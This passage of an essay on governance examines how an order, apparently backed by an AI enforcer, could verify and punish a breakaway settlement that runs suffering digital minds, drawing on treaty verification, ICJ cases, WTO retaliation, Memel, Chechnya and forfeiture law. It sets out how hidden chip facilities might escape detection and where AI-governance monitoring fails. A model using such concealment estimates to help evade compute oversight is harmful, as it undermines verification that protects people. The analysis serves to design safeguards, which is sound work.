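Treaties on AI development mostly target large training runs, so some of the methods don't suit the settlers' condition. One of the more promising methods limits how fast data can move between groups of chips, so that the groups can run finished models but can't train large new ones together. A program that suffered while running normally would pass this check. To catch it, inspectors would have to monitor everything finished models do, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult because it means knowing about every copy. They also judge that most of the methods they surveyed need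 years of research, although physical access could often make up for missing technology.

Undeclared machines are even harder to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that observers could find most facilities with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment in satellite images. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside. If owners actively conceal their facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden facility with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

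Those estimates use public information about facilities on Earth, and an AI enforcer might do considerably better. It could also count the settlers' chips when they left, which would be easier than searching for hidden buildings later. But the count would go out of date once the settlers made their own chips, and a handful of suffering minds might fit in a building too small to notice.

People who work at the site could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the enforcer's sensors. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors might interview the researchers, operators, equipment sellers and air-conditioning technicians involved in a data centre. A technician could tell inspectors about a second server room, but not whether anything in it was in pain.

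### Who has to prove what?

The enforcer can prove the charge by finding one forbidden program, while the settlers could prove their innocence only by accounting for every machine they had ever owned and showing that there were no others. That is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on the enforcer, and international courts normally put it on the party making the claim. The enforcer should also have to disclose its evidence before the settlers answer, because it is hard to rebut a charge without knowing its basis, as Foysal's account of Ukraine's case shows.

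But the settlers control most of the evidence, so a strict rule could make a true charge impossible to prove. The ICJ dealt with this problem in its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court held that Albania's control of its waters didn't shift the burden of proof but did allow Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence. It concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible. It also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for evidence without permission.

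The same approach would suit the settlers' case. Suppose electricity records show a large load that the declared jobs don't account for. The enforcer would still have to prove the charge, but it could use the records as evidence, and the settlers would have a good reason to explain the load. To search the data centre, the enforcer would have to ask the tribunal.

The settlers might refuse to let anyone in, and even innocent groups can have reasons to refuse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. Iraq obstructed inspectors even after destroying most of the weapons they were looking for. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain itself withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court declined to hold this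 against it.

How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent groups refuse. If 90% of guilty groups and 30% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal alone would raise the probability of guilt from 2% to only 6%. After one alarm, a refusal would raise it from 28% to 54%, which is enough in the table to close the data centre but far too little for forced reabsorption. Even 54% may be too high, because a false accusation could make an innocent group distrustful and more likely to refuse.

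A refusal should count against the settlers only if the tribunal ordered the inspection and limited it to what the charge required. Otherwise the enforcer could demand access that nobody would grant and treat the refusal as evidence. If the exit agreement requires the settlers to accept properly ordered inspections, refusing one is itself a breach. The tribunal could then punish the refusal without ruling on what the inspection would have found.

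Inspectors need enough access to test the charge, which is usually much less than full access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on "managed access", a country under inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way. In the settlers' data centre, inspectors could similarly run an agreed test that reported only whether a program had a forbidden feature.

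Scher and Thiergart describe chips with protected areas that run only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could use these to test a program without seeing how it works, and to confirm that it was the same program the settlers normally ran. But existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state, let alone a superhuman enforcer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to monitor the connection between a data centre and the outside world without processors that both sides have to trust. That could help show what entered and left, but not what happened to a mind that stayed inside. Where the technology is inadequate, a small panel could examine the programs in person under a strict duty of confidentiality, as panels in Britain already do when they review proposals for animal research.

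Good protection for secrets also makes a refusal stronger evidence of guilt, because it removes an innocent group's best reason to refuse. If only 5% of innocent groups still refused, a refusal after one alarm would raise the probability of guilt to 87% instead of 54%.

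## Which responses are proportionate to which violations?

Suppose the judges have upheld a charge that a private firm in the settlement ran suffering minds on 100 rented chips for a year. The settlement's government didn't know. The judges must now choose a remedy, and they can't tell whether one is proportionate until they know what it is meant to achieve.

If the aim is to stop the breach, the remedy should do what is needed to stop it and no more. Switching off the 100 chips would end the suffering, so seizing the settlement's other 50,000 would be excessive, however terrible the year had been.

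If the aim is to repair the harm, the size of the harm matters most. The firm might have to give the surviving minds a decent existence and pay for the computing power they need. It would owe them this even if it had stopped the moment inspectors arrived.

The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how much a cheat stands to gain and how likely inspectors are to catch it. Suppose a firm can make a profit of 10 units by cheating. If inspectors catch one such firm in five, the penalty must exceed 50 units to make cheating unprofitable on average. If they catch 95%, a penalty above about 10.5 units is enough. An order with excellent surveillance can therefore deter cheating with fairly mild penalties.

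A remedy can also aim to take away the wrongdoer's means to offend again. This aim concerns only future risk, and it has no natural limit. Almost any powerful computer might be able to run a suffering mind, so making a repeat impossible would require removing every computer.

The judges should say which aim each part of their ruling serves. Otherwise the enforcer could seize chips to stop the suffering, keep them to deter others, and then refuse to return them in case the settlers reoffend.

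### What one state may do to another

A *countermeasure* is an act that international law would normally forbid but allows in response to another state's breach. Suppose the order has promised the settlers cheap energy, and the settlers have promised to admit inspectors. If the settlers refuse to let the inspectors in, the order might withhold some of the energy until they do.

In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out rules for responding to violations in articles 49 to 54, which *Countermeasures* reprints with the Commission's commentary. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts and arbitrators often rely on them. According to the think tank Chatham House, lawyers generally regard the basic right in article 49 as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

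Before acting, the injured state has to call on the other state to stop and make amends. It also has to give notice of what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, but it can skip these two steps if it urgently needs to protect its rights, for example by freezing assets before their owner moves them. It may not use or threaten force, or violate fundamental human rights. It must keep using any procedure the two states have agreed on for settling the dispute, so the order couldn't answer a breach by boycotting the tribunal.

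Countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury, taking account of how serious the breach was and which rights are at stake. Their purpose is to induce the wrongdoer to comply, not to punish it, so the injured state should choose steps it can reverse. It has to suspend them only when the breach has stopped and a court that can issue binding decisions is hearing the case, which means it can keep them in place during a trial if the breach continues. It can also resume them if the other side stalls the trial in bad faith. It must end them once the wrongdoer has complied and made amends.

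A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk, because if there was no breach, it has itself broken the law. In 1914 Portuguese soldiers in Angola killed three Germans at the fort of Naulilaa after a misunderstanding that a poor interpreter had made worse. German troops responded by destroying several Portuguese posts. In 1928 arbitrators ruled that Germany had acted unlawfully because the killings had not breached international law, Germany hadn't first asked Portugal for redress, and its response was out of all proportion to the killings.

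These rules would not fully protect the settlers, because they restrain only acts that would otherwise be unlawful. A state that withdraws voluntary aid or trade is acting in an unfriendly but lawful way. If the order had never promised to sell the settlers energy or spare parts, it could cut them off over a rumour. The exit agreement should therefore treat the withdrawal of anything the settlers can't live without as a countermeasure, whether or not the order had promised it.

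The rules are also written for an injured state, but the main victims here are the minds in the data centre. The order could say that the settlers made their promise to it, but its own loss is close to nothing, so a response commensurate with that loss would be too. States have a similar problem when a government abuses its own people and no other country suffers. The Commission left open whether other states may take countermeasures in such cases, which *Third-party countermeasures* calls a last-ditch compromise after a handful of influential states objected. The order and the settlers could agree in advance that harm to the minds counts as the injury. An independent advocate for the minds, rather than the enforcer, could then argue how large that harm was.

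### The diverted Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended much of its work in 1989, after intense criticism at home, and then abandoned part of it. Czechoslovakia had almost finished its main works, so it built a substitute on its own territory. In October 1992 it began diverting the river, eventually taking between 80% and 90% of the water.

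In *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice held by 14 votes to 1 that Hungary had no right to abandon the works, and by 10 votes to 5 that Czechoslovakia had no right to put its substitute into operation. Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work and had directed its response at the country in breach. But the response was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of a fair share of their common river.

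Slovakia, which inherited the case, argued that Hungary had accepted a diversion in the original treaty. The judges replied that Hungary had accepted it only as part of a joint project with shared benefits. If the settlers had agreed that a joint committee may close a data centre, they could similarly argue that they hadn't agreed to let the enforcer close it alone.

By 9 votes to 6, the judges also held that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build the substitute, as long as it didn't divert the river. An enforcer could likewise prepare a remedy while the case continued. Setting aside safe machines for the minds seems harmless, but massing an invasion force seems less so, because it would itself be a threat.

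The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* explains that the judges considered what kind of rights were at stake as well as quantities. They did not try to put a monetary value on Hungary's breach and compare it with the lost water. Such flexibility can also help the accuser, as it did in a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France. France had refused to let the American airline Pan Am change to a different aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast, and the United States responded with an order suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American response was harsher in economic terms, but the arbitrators accepted it, partly because the United States was defending a principle that affected its air agreements with many other countries.

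An AI enforcer could say the same about every breach, since other departed groups will always be watching. Judges should give that argument little weight, or they could ruin one settlement as an example to the rest.

### Ending the agreement

Hungary had also tried to end the treaty altogether. Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lets one party end a two-party treaty if the other commits a *material breach*. A material breach is rejecting the treaty without justification or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose.

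Hungary relied mainly on the Czechoslovak substitute to justify ending the treaty. But the breach hadn't happened yet when Hungary announced the termination in May 1992, with six days' notice, because Czechoslovakia didn't divert the river until five months later. The judges held by 11 votes to 4 that the treaty survived. They also held that Hungary's own earlier breach had damaged its right to end the treaty, and that two countries don't cancel a treaty by both breaking it. An enforcer that had spied on the settlers beyond the agreed limits might face the same objection.

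Article 60 would be a dangerous rule for the settlers because it depends on the importance of the provision violated, not the size of the violation. A ban on suffering minds is essential to their agreement, so a single unhappy program might count as a material breach.

The rule wouldn't help the minds much either, because ending the agreement would also free the settlers from the ban. Czechoslovakia had a similar problem. The judges noted that it could have ended the treaty when Hungary stopped work, but this wouldn't have brought the dams any closer to completion. The order might claim that it regains its old authority over the settlers once the agreement ends, but article 60 gives it no such right.

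A better clause would define a material breach by its scale and by whether the settlers persisted after a warning. It would also keep the protections for people and digital minds in force whatever happened to the rest of the agreement. Article 60 has a similar exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people.

### Trimming a $520 million claim

A government that wins a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) can't simply choose its own retaliation. In the 1990s the European Communities, now part of the EU, favoured bananas from certain African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, which hurt American companies that distributed Latin American fruit. WTO judges found the system unlawful, and the Europeans revised it. The United States argued that the new version still discriminated, and asked for permission to retaliate against $520 million of European trade a year.

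The WTO's *European Communities* (1999) explains how three arbitrators cut the request to $191.4 million, 37% of the original amount. They compared the value of the relevant American trade with what it would have been under a lawful system. The result depended heavily on which lawful system they assumed. When they asked the United States to estimate the figure for four systems, its estimates ranged from $326.9 million to $619.8 million. The arbitrators chose a different system, in which the quantity and price of bananas stayed the same and only the allocation of import licences changed.

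The arbitrators refused to count American fertiliser and machinery that Latin American growers would have bought, because any claim over those bananas belonged to the countries that grew them. Otherwise several governments could have retaliated over the same lost sale. The arbitrators also found nothing in the rules to justify a punitive response, and said they would allow no retaliation if the United States couldn't show a loss. In another WTO arbitration that year, over hormone-treated beef, the United States claimed $202 million a year and the Europeans admitted to $53.3 million at most. The arbitrators allowed $116.8 million.

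An accuser has a reason to overstate its injury, so the settlers' tribunal should copy this step. It could ask what would have happened if the firm had kept the condition, and measure the harm against that. The estimates would be much less certain than the arbitrators' were, because suffering has no market price as bananas do. Refusing to count other parties' losses, as the arbitrators did, would be a mistake here, because a mind on a server, unlike a banana-growing country, probably can't bring its own case.

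Another weakness of WTO retaliation as a model is that it only applies while a breach continues. A government that cheats for several years and then complies usually faces no penalty for those years. Under a similar rule, a firm in the settlement could run suffering minds until inspectors came, then stop at once and keep the profit. The tribunal therefore needs a separate power to order repair and fines.

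The banana case also shows how hard it is to make a strong party wait. On 3 March 1999, more than a month before the arbitrators announced their figure, the United States began requiring importers to post bonds against 100% duties on the full $520 million list. According to the European Commission's *WT/DS27*, formal permission to retaliate for the smaller sum came on 19 April. A WTO panel later ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully in March.

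The system has since become much weaker. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to take new appeals since December 2019. Panels still issue first rulings, but a losing government can appeal to the empty body, which stops the ruling from taking effect and the winner from asking for retaliation. The EU, China, Japan and dozens of other members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States hasn't. To prevent a similar deadlock, the exit agreement could keep judges in office until their successors arrive.

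### Why small breaches need small penalties

The economist George Stigler argued for graded penalties in "The Optimum Enforcement of Laws" (1970). A thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. If the penalty rises with each step up in the offence, the thief has a reason to take less, an incentive Stigler called *marginal deterrence*.

Suppose the settlers would lose their independence, which they value at 100 units, over any suffering mind. A firm discovers that a careless design has created one. If the settlers report it, they lose 100 for certain, whereas if they hide it, they lose 100 only if someone finds out. So they hide it, and they might even delete the mind to destroy the evidence. Running a million more such minds would also add nothing to the penalty.

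Now suppose they lose 2 units for reporting an accident, 10 for hiding it, and 100 for expanding the operation or deleting the minds. Reporting is then better than hiding whenever the chance of discovery is above 20%, and no option is worse for them than deleting the minds.

Even the harshest penalty would not prevent every breach, because it can't deter accidents or honest mistakes about which programs feel anything. There will probably be plenty of both while the science is so uncertain. But some firms will treat low penalties as a fee for breaking the rules, which is a good reason to raise penalties for repeat offenders.

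The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found penalties of this kind in communities that had successfully shared water, forests or pastures, some of them for centuries (*Governing the Commons*, 1990). First offenders often paid very little, and penalties rose with the seriousness of the offence and the number of repeats, sometimes as far as banishment. When farmers in one Japanese village cut poles on the common land before the permitted date because their vegetables needed support at once, they only had to donate to the village school.

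Ostrom argued that a small fine reminds offenders that their neighbours are watching and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught, while a large fine on somebody in unusual difficulty causes resentment. The successful communities she studied had several other things in common, so it is hard to say how much the graded penalties contributed to their success.

The comparison with the settlers also has a limit. Villagers who took too much water mostly harmed one another, and any of them might be the next to need leniency. The minds in the data centre gain nothing from leniency towards the firm that runs them. The tribunal should therefore stop a first offence promptly, even if it punishes it lightly.

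### Remedies in the draft superintelligence treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists more remedies. Under article XI, if the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or restrictions on AI work, make a country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions.

Article XII defines those actions, which include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A country may take them if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to, and if the action is necessary and proportionate. They are a last resort, so except in emergencies, countries should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A country that uses force has to stop once the threat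 is gone, and the article has several safeguards against using the threat as a pretext.

The draft lists remedies roughly from mild to severe, but it doesn't match them to particular violations, apart from the special test for force. A country that had declared its chips a week late couldn't tell from the list whether to expect another camera or the loss of its hardware. Stigler's argument suggests this vagueness would discourage minor offenders from coming forward.

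Scher and colleagues justify force as self-defence, arguing that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten everyone. That reasoning doesn't extend to the settlers, because suffering minds in a server room threaten nobody outside it. The order would have to justify force as defence of others, which is much more disputed. The milder remedies carry over better, because extra monitoring makes a repeat violation easier to catch and a smaller stock of chips limits its scale.

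### A ladder for the settlement

The table below puts these ideas together for the settlers' case. The proof required would rise with the harm a mistake could do.

| Response | When the tribunal could order it | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | There is specific evidence against particular machines | The inspectors can answer the charge |
| Correction period | The settlers admit a breach, or the tribunal finds one | The settlers fix the fault and pass a second inspection |
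| Sanctions on those responsible | Someone acted knowingly or recklessly, or ignored the deadline | The offender has paid or served the penalty |
| Limits on hardware | The government took part, or failed to stop repeated breaches | A fixed date, unless the tribunal renews them |
| Removal of the affected minds | They would go on suffering if they stayed | The minds are safe and free to return |

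Most accidental violations should require no response beyond the correction period. The firm might get 30 days to redesign its program and bring its records up to date. If the program stays paused throughout, the settlers have time to fix the problem without the minds suffering in the meantime.

Limits on hardware should target the part of the settlement that committed the violation. The firm's 100 chips are 0.2% of the settlement's 50,100, so the tribunal could confiscate them or put them under permanent monitoring without affecting the machines that run the hospitals. A limit on the whole settlement would make sense only if its government kept protecting offenders.

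Removal comes last because it is the hardest response to undo, but it needn't wait for the other steps to fail, since it is meant as a rescue rather than a punishment. If the owner keeps restarting the minds, they may have to be moved in the first week. They might think of the settlement as home, though, so the tribunal should at least ask whether they want to leave, even if their makers may have trained them to give a certain answer. Moving them also won't help if they suffer because of how their minds work. Somebody would then have to alter them, perhaps so much that they became different minds.

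Repeat offenders would start higher on the ladder, as would anyone who deleted minds to hide them. Accusations that the tribunal had rejected shouldn't count as earlier offences, or the enforcer could push a settlement up the ladder just by accusing it often. Each move up should also require a new ruling.

### Punishing people instead of the settlement

The tribunal could fine the firm's owners, freeze their assets, or bar its engineers from running large programs. These penalties are fairer than a blockade because they fall on the people who made the decision. The other settlers would also have a reason to cooperate, since they would lose little by handing over evidence. The commentary in *Countermeasures* quotes a UN committee that made a similar distinction between putting pressure on a governing elite and inflicting suffering on a country's most vulnerable people.

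The exit agreement could strengthen this protection by giving rights to each settler directly. In 2008 arbitrators heard a claim by an American company, Corn Products International, against a Mexican tax that Mexico said was a countermeasure against the United States. The arbitrators held that the trade agreement between the countries gave investors rights of their own, which Mexico couldn't take away because of their government's conduct. By the same logic, a settler with a personal right to property or medical care would keep it even if the settlement's government had broken the exit condition.

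Evidence about human governments suggests that targeted sanctions more often restrict a target than change its behaviour. In *Targeted Sanctions* (2016), Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho judged that UN targeted sanctions changed the target's behaviour in about a tenth of cases and restricted what it could do in just over a quarter. An AI enforcer might do better, because it could freeze an account everywhere at once.

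The settlers' own courts should normally try the offenders first. Scher and colleagues similarly leave it to governments to punish their own individual researchers, with penalties that must be proportionate and strong enough to deter. Because the settlers' courts could hold sham trials, the tribunal could have the power to step in when they are unwilling or unable to prosecute properly. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, has the same power when a country fails to prosecute for those reasons.

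Sometimes the blame is collective. If most settlers had voted to create the minds, punishing three engineers would be scapegoating, and the settlement's treasury should pay for the repair. But the children and the people who voted against creating the minds would share the cost, so the tribunal should protect food, power and medical care.

### When the suffering may be happening now

With fast-running programs, the tribunal may need to act before it knows whether they suffer. The Commission's exception for urgent countermeasures is a useful precedent because it covers temporary freezes that keep a situation from getting worse. But the Commission also says that once a court is available, the court's interim orders should replace a state's own measures as far as possible.

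The enforcer's emergency power to pause programs should follow the same pattern. The enforcer could first demand that the settlers pause the suspect programs themselves, and step in only if they haven't done so within a few minutes. Everything else in the data centre should keep running.

Slowing a program down may be a sufficient response where people depend on it. If a mind runs at 1,000 times human speed, slowing it to human speed would reduce the time it experiences each day from 1,000 days to one. That would prevent 99.9% of the suffering if suffering is proportional to the time the mind experiences. A program that schedules a hospital's operations might still do its job at that speed, though one that controls a ventilator might not.

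If the charge fails, the enforcer should compensate the settlers, just as a state is responsible for a mistaken countermeasure. Money may matter little to an enforcer that controls the order's resources, so the tribunal could also refuse to permit further pauses based on the same kind of evidence.

Interim measures should only stop possible suffering and preserve evidence. The enforcer may need to pause a program within minutes, but fines and the confiscation of unused chips can wait for the ruling.

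## Can forced reabsorption ever be a proportionate remedy?

Unlike every response on that ladder, forced reabsorption would end the settlers' self-government. A private firm with 100 rented chips is not nearly serious enough to justify that, so defenders of forced reabsorption need a much more serious example.

Suppose the settlement's own government runs a million copies of human brains and uses them in painful medical experiments. Because the copies are exact, there is little doubt that they suffer. Most voters supported the project. The tribunal has ordered the government to stop and has twice confiscated its chips, but each time the government has secretly built another data centre.

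The settlers left the order because they valued the freedom to leave, and they now hold a million copied minds who have no such freedom. They can hardly appeal to a right they deny their victims. Their vote doesn't help them either, since the minds couldn't take part. The milder measures work only if the government gives in or runs out of hardware, and it has done neither. Trying another measure could also mean years more suffering for the minds if they run much faster than human brains.

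### Who else would pay?

Reabsorption would also fall on the children and on everyone who opposed the experiments. The earlier formula for the standard of proof left this harm out, and including it makes a large difference. Let *H* be the harm that reabsorption does to innocent people when the charge is true. Let *M* now be only the suffering that reabsorption would prevent and milder measures would not. Acting does *pH* + (1 − *p*)*W* of harm on average, and holding back does *pM*, so acting is better when:

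*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M* − *H*)

If *H* is larger than *M*, reabsorption does more harm than it prevents, even when the judge is certain. Suppose reabsorbing an innocent settlement would do 180 units of harm, as before, and 60% of the settlers had no part in the experiments. Then *H* is 108, even if the guilty settlers' losses count for nothing. Preventing 20 units of suffering could never justify reabsorption. Preventing 1,000 units would justify it at any probability above about 17%, which is far too low, so the exit agreement still needs a fixed minimum probability.

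A second objection is that reabsorption weakens everyone's right to leave. Other departed groups would learn that their independence lasts only as long as the order permits it, and some might start hiding things or arming themselves. The government would also have less reason to treat its remaining members well if leaving were less secure. This objection seems fairly weak in the present example. The settlers left on a condition, and groups that keep their own conditions have little to fear from a ruling confined to facts this extreme. The objection would be much stronger if the order could reabsorb a group over one careless firm.

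Forced reabsorption would also be very hard to undo. The settlers would scatter, their officials would find other work, and their children would grow up under the order's laws. The Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states in 1940, and they regained independence in 1991 only because the Soviet Union was falling apart. An order that an AI keeps stable might never give the settlers that chance. And if the order already wanted the settlement back, reabsorption would reward it for making the accusation.

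### The Memel judgment

In *Interpretation of the Statute of the Memel Territory* (1932), the Permanent Court of International Justice had to decide how far a state may go against the government of a self-governing territory that has exceeded its powers.

Memel, now Klaipėda, was a Baltic port that Germany lost, with the land around it, after the First World War. In 1924 Britain, France, Italy and Japan transferred the territory to Lithuania on condition that Memel could run its own local affairs. Memel had an elected chamber and an executive called the Directorate. A governor representing Lithuania appointed the Directorate's president. The comparison with the settlers is loose, because Memel remained part of Lithuania.

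In December 1931 the president, Otto Böttcher, met German officials in Berlin without telling the Lithuanian government. He said he had gone privately, as an expert on farming, but he had charged the trip to public funds. The governor advised him to resign. The chamber backed him by 15 votes to 4, but the governor dismissed him in February 1932. His eventual successor, a headmaster called Simaitis, formed a Directorate that lost a confidence vote by 22 to 5. Simaitis then read out the governor's decree dissolving the chamber.

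The four powers sued Lithuania in April and received a judgment in August. By 10 votes to 5, the judges upheld Böttcher's dismissal but ruled that the governor had no right to dissolve the chamber.

Memel's Statute, the treaty text that set out its powers, did not mention a right to dismiss the president. Under Article 17, he would hold office as long as he had the chamber's confidence. *Dissenting Opinion*, by four judges including de Bustamante and Altamira, relied on that article. The majority replied that it protected a president only while he acted within Memel's powers, since otherwise he could break the Statute freely as long as the chamber supported him. Foreign relations belonged to Lithuania, so Böttcher, the president, had exceeded those powers.

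But the majority allowed the governor to dismiss the president only for serious acts that violated the treaty and were likely to harm Lithuania's sovereign rights, and only if no other means were available. They decided that treating the Berlin talks as void wouldn't have stopped the president from trying again. The governor could judge first whether the conditions for dismissal were met, but the four powers could challenge his decision in court. The majority also held that dismissing the president didn't by itself end the appointments of the Directorate's other members, who were entitled to stay until replaced.

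The governor could dissolve the chamber only with the Directorate's consent. Simaitis's Directorate consented, but the chamber had never accepted that Directorate. The judges reasoned that its consent didn't count, because a Directorate the chamber hadn't accepted might express only the views of the governor and the man he had appointed.

That part of the ruling could be very useful to the settlers, because an enforcer might remove their government, install a friendly one, and announce that the settlement had asked to rejoin the order. In Memel, the four powers similarly suggested that the governor had appointed Simaitis just to get a dissolution. The judges found that the facts didn't support this, but under their rule the governor's motive made no difference. The exit agreement could likewise say that only a body the settlers had chosen before any intervention, or a free vote afterwards,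 can consent to reabsorption.

The ruling on Böttcher also suggests that a majority vote can't excuse a serious breach, and that the remedy should target the person responsible and leave the institutions in place. In the settlement, the tribunal could remove the ministers who ordered the experiments without abolishing the government.

Other parts of the judgment would be dangerous to copy. The majority held that any power the Statute didn't give to Memel stayed with Lithuania. If a tribunal read the settlers' agreement that way, every gap in the drafting would favour the order, so the agreement should state the opposite rule. The judges also inferred what Böttcher had wanted in Berlin from his expenses and from the help the German consul gave him. Such an inference might be enough to dismiss one official, but it would be a poor basis for ending a settlement's independence.

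Memel's voters had already elected a new chamber by the time of the judgment. The judges said that dissolving the old chamber had breached the treaty but still had effect in domestic law, so the old chamber didn't return. An unlawful reabsorption might likewise stand unless the tribunal could suspend it in advance. The court also could not protect Memel from a stronger neighbour. Lithuania surrendered the territory and its 152,000 people to Germany in March 1939, according to UPI's *Lithuania under martial law, gives up Memel to Germany* (1939).

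### Chechnya, 1996 to 1999

In Chechnya, Russia ended a breakaway government's independence before any neutral body had ruled on the charges.

Chechnya, a mostly Muslim republic in the Caucasus, declared independence in 1991, and Russia failed to regain it in a war that began in 1994. The fighting ended with the *Khasavyourt Joint Declaration and Principles for Mutual Relations* (1996). Both sides ruled out force and gave themselves until the end of 2001 to agree on their future relations. Russian troops were to leave by 31 December 1996, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster.

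The agreement contained something like exit conditions. Chechen law had to respect human rights and guarantee the security of all residents, whatever their ethnic origin or religion. A joint commission would monitor measures against crime and terrorism, but nobody was assigned to decide whether either side had broken its promises. In May 1997 the two presidents signed a short peace treaty that renounced force for good, but it didn't create a tribunal either.

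The Chechen president, Aslan Maskhadov, never fully controlled his territory, where kidnapping became common. In August 1999 two Islamist commanders, Shamil Basayev and Ibn al-Khattab, led fighters from Chechnya into the neighbouring Russian republic of Dagestan. Between 4 and 16 September, bombs hit four apartment buildings in the Russian cities of Buynaksk, Moscow and Volgodonsk and killed about 300 people. Russia blamed Chechen militants, and Maskhadov denied any part in the attacks. By 23 September Russian aircraft were bombing the Chechen capital, Grozny, and a ground invasion soon followed. Russia took Grozny early in 2000 and installed its own administration that summer.

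People still disagree about who planted the bombs. Russian courts convicted several men and ruled that Khattab and another Islamist commander had ordered the attacks. The historian Amy Knight and the journalist David Satter are among those who argue that Russia's security service, the FSB, was responsible. They say it wanted to win support for a war and for Vladimir Putin, then prime minister.

Much of their case rests on an incident in the city of Ryazan. On 22 September a resident saw men carrying sacks into the basement of an apartment building, and police found a detonator and a timer attached. A first test reportedly detected explosives. FSB agents had planted the sacks, and the agency's director said it had been a training exercise and the sacks held sugar. The Russian parliament refused to investigate. Two members of an independent commission later died in apparent assassinations,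 and a court jailed its lawyer for revealing state secrets.

The Russian journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan believe that Ryazan really was an exercise, and Soldatov suggests that the authorities' secrecy may reflect paranoia more than guilt. The scholar Robert Bruce Ware thinks the simplest explanation is that Islamists from the region wanted revenge for Russian attacks in Dagestan. The political scientist Brian Taylor notes that the raid on Dagestan had already given Russia a reason for war, and that such a large plot would have been hard to keep secret. He considers the evidence too fragmentary to settle the question, which seems fair given what is public.

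The case for reabsorbing Chechnya was weak whoever planted the bombs. If the FSB did, the charge was fabricated. If Islamist militants did, that still didn't show that Maskhadov's government had ordered the bombings, and the FSB itself didn't accuse him of it. The raid on Dagestan was real and serious, and a tribunal might have held his government responsible for failing to prevent it. That could have justified defending Dagestan, pursuing the commanders and perhaps controlling the border. The tribunal would then have had to ask whether anything less than conquest could stop further raids.

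The accusing state's courts convicted people over the bombings between 2001 and 2004, after the war had ended Chechen self-government. Even an acquittal would have come too late to restore it.

Chechnya differs from the settlement in two ways. Russia had never accepted that Chechnya was independent, and fighters based there had attacked people outside it. The settlers' experiments threaten nobody outside the data centre, so the order can take more time to hear the case, but any delay leaves the minds inside at risk.

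### Losing a whole lease over one breach

Private law has long had a way to deal with penalties that take everything. English leases usually let the landlord end, or *forfeit*, the lease if the tenant breaks a term. A tenant who sublets a room without permission could in theory lose a property worth £1 million. Courts can prevent this by granting *relief against forfeiture*, which lets the tenant keep the lease on terms such as repairing the damage and paying the landlord's costs.

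The procedure also slows the landlord down. Under section 146 of the Law of Property Act 1925, for most breaches other than unpaid rent, the landlord must send a notice that identifies the breach and requires the tenant to put it right if possible, then allow a reasonable time. Since 2005, a landlord under a long residential lease normally hasn't been able to send that notice until the tenant admits the breach or a court or tribunal finds one.

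In *Shiloh Spinners v Harding* (1973), Lord Wilberforce said that a judge deciding whether to grant relief from forfeiture should consider factors including the tenant's conduct, whether the breach was wilful, how serious it was, and how the value of the property compares with the damage. The court refused relief in that case because the breaches were clear and deliberate. But courts sometimes grant relief even when a breach was deliberate. In *Freifeld v West Kensington Court* (2015), tenants had knowingly sublet premises without consent, and their lease was worth at least £1 million. The Court of Appeal thought forfeiture would give the landlord an undeserved windfall, so it gave the tenants six months to sell the lease.

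That solution removed the bad tenants without handing the property to their accuser. A tribunal could similarly require the settlers to replace their government while leaving the settlement independent.

The settlers' government would still struggle to win relief, because its breach was deliberate, it broke two earlier orders, and nobody can undo what the minds have already been through. The case for acting quickly is also stronger than it is with a lease. A landlord's loss is mostly money, so waiting for a tenant to put things right does limited harm, whereas waiting could be terrible for the minds. But the case for taking away the settlement's independence is weaker, because that independence belongs just as much to the people who opposed the experiments, while a lease belongs to the tenant who broke it.

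### What would be left for reabsorption to do?

An enforcer that can conquer the settlement can also enter its data centres and remove the minds. Once the minds are safe, permanent reabsorption adds only protection against a repeat, and other measures may provide enough of that.

Removing the existing minds helps them, but the government could make more if it had kept the original brain scans. Inspectors could seize the scans, though they might miss a hidden copy small enough to fit in a pocket.

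The enforcer could also disable the equipment the experiments depend on, such as brain scanners or the factory that makes the chips. This would make a repeat slower and easier to notice, but it can also provoke one. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret weapons programme.

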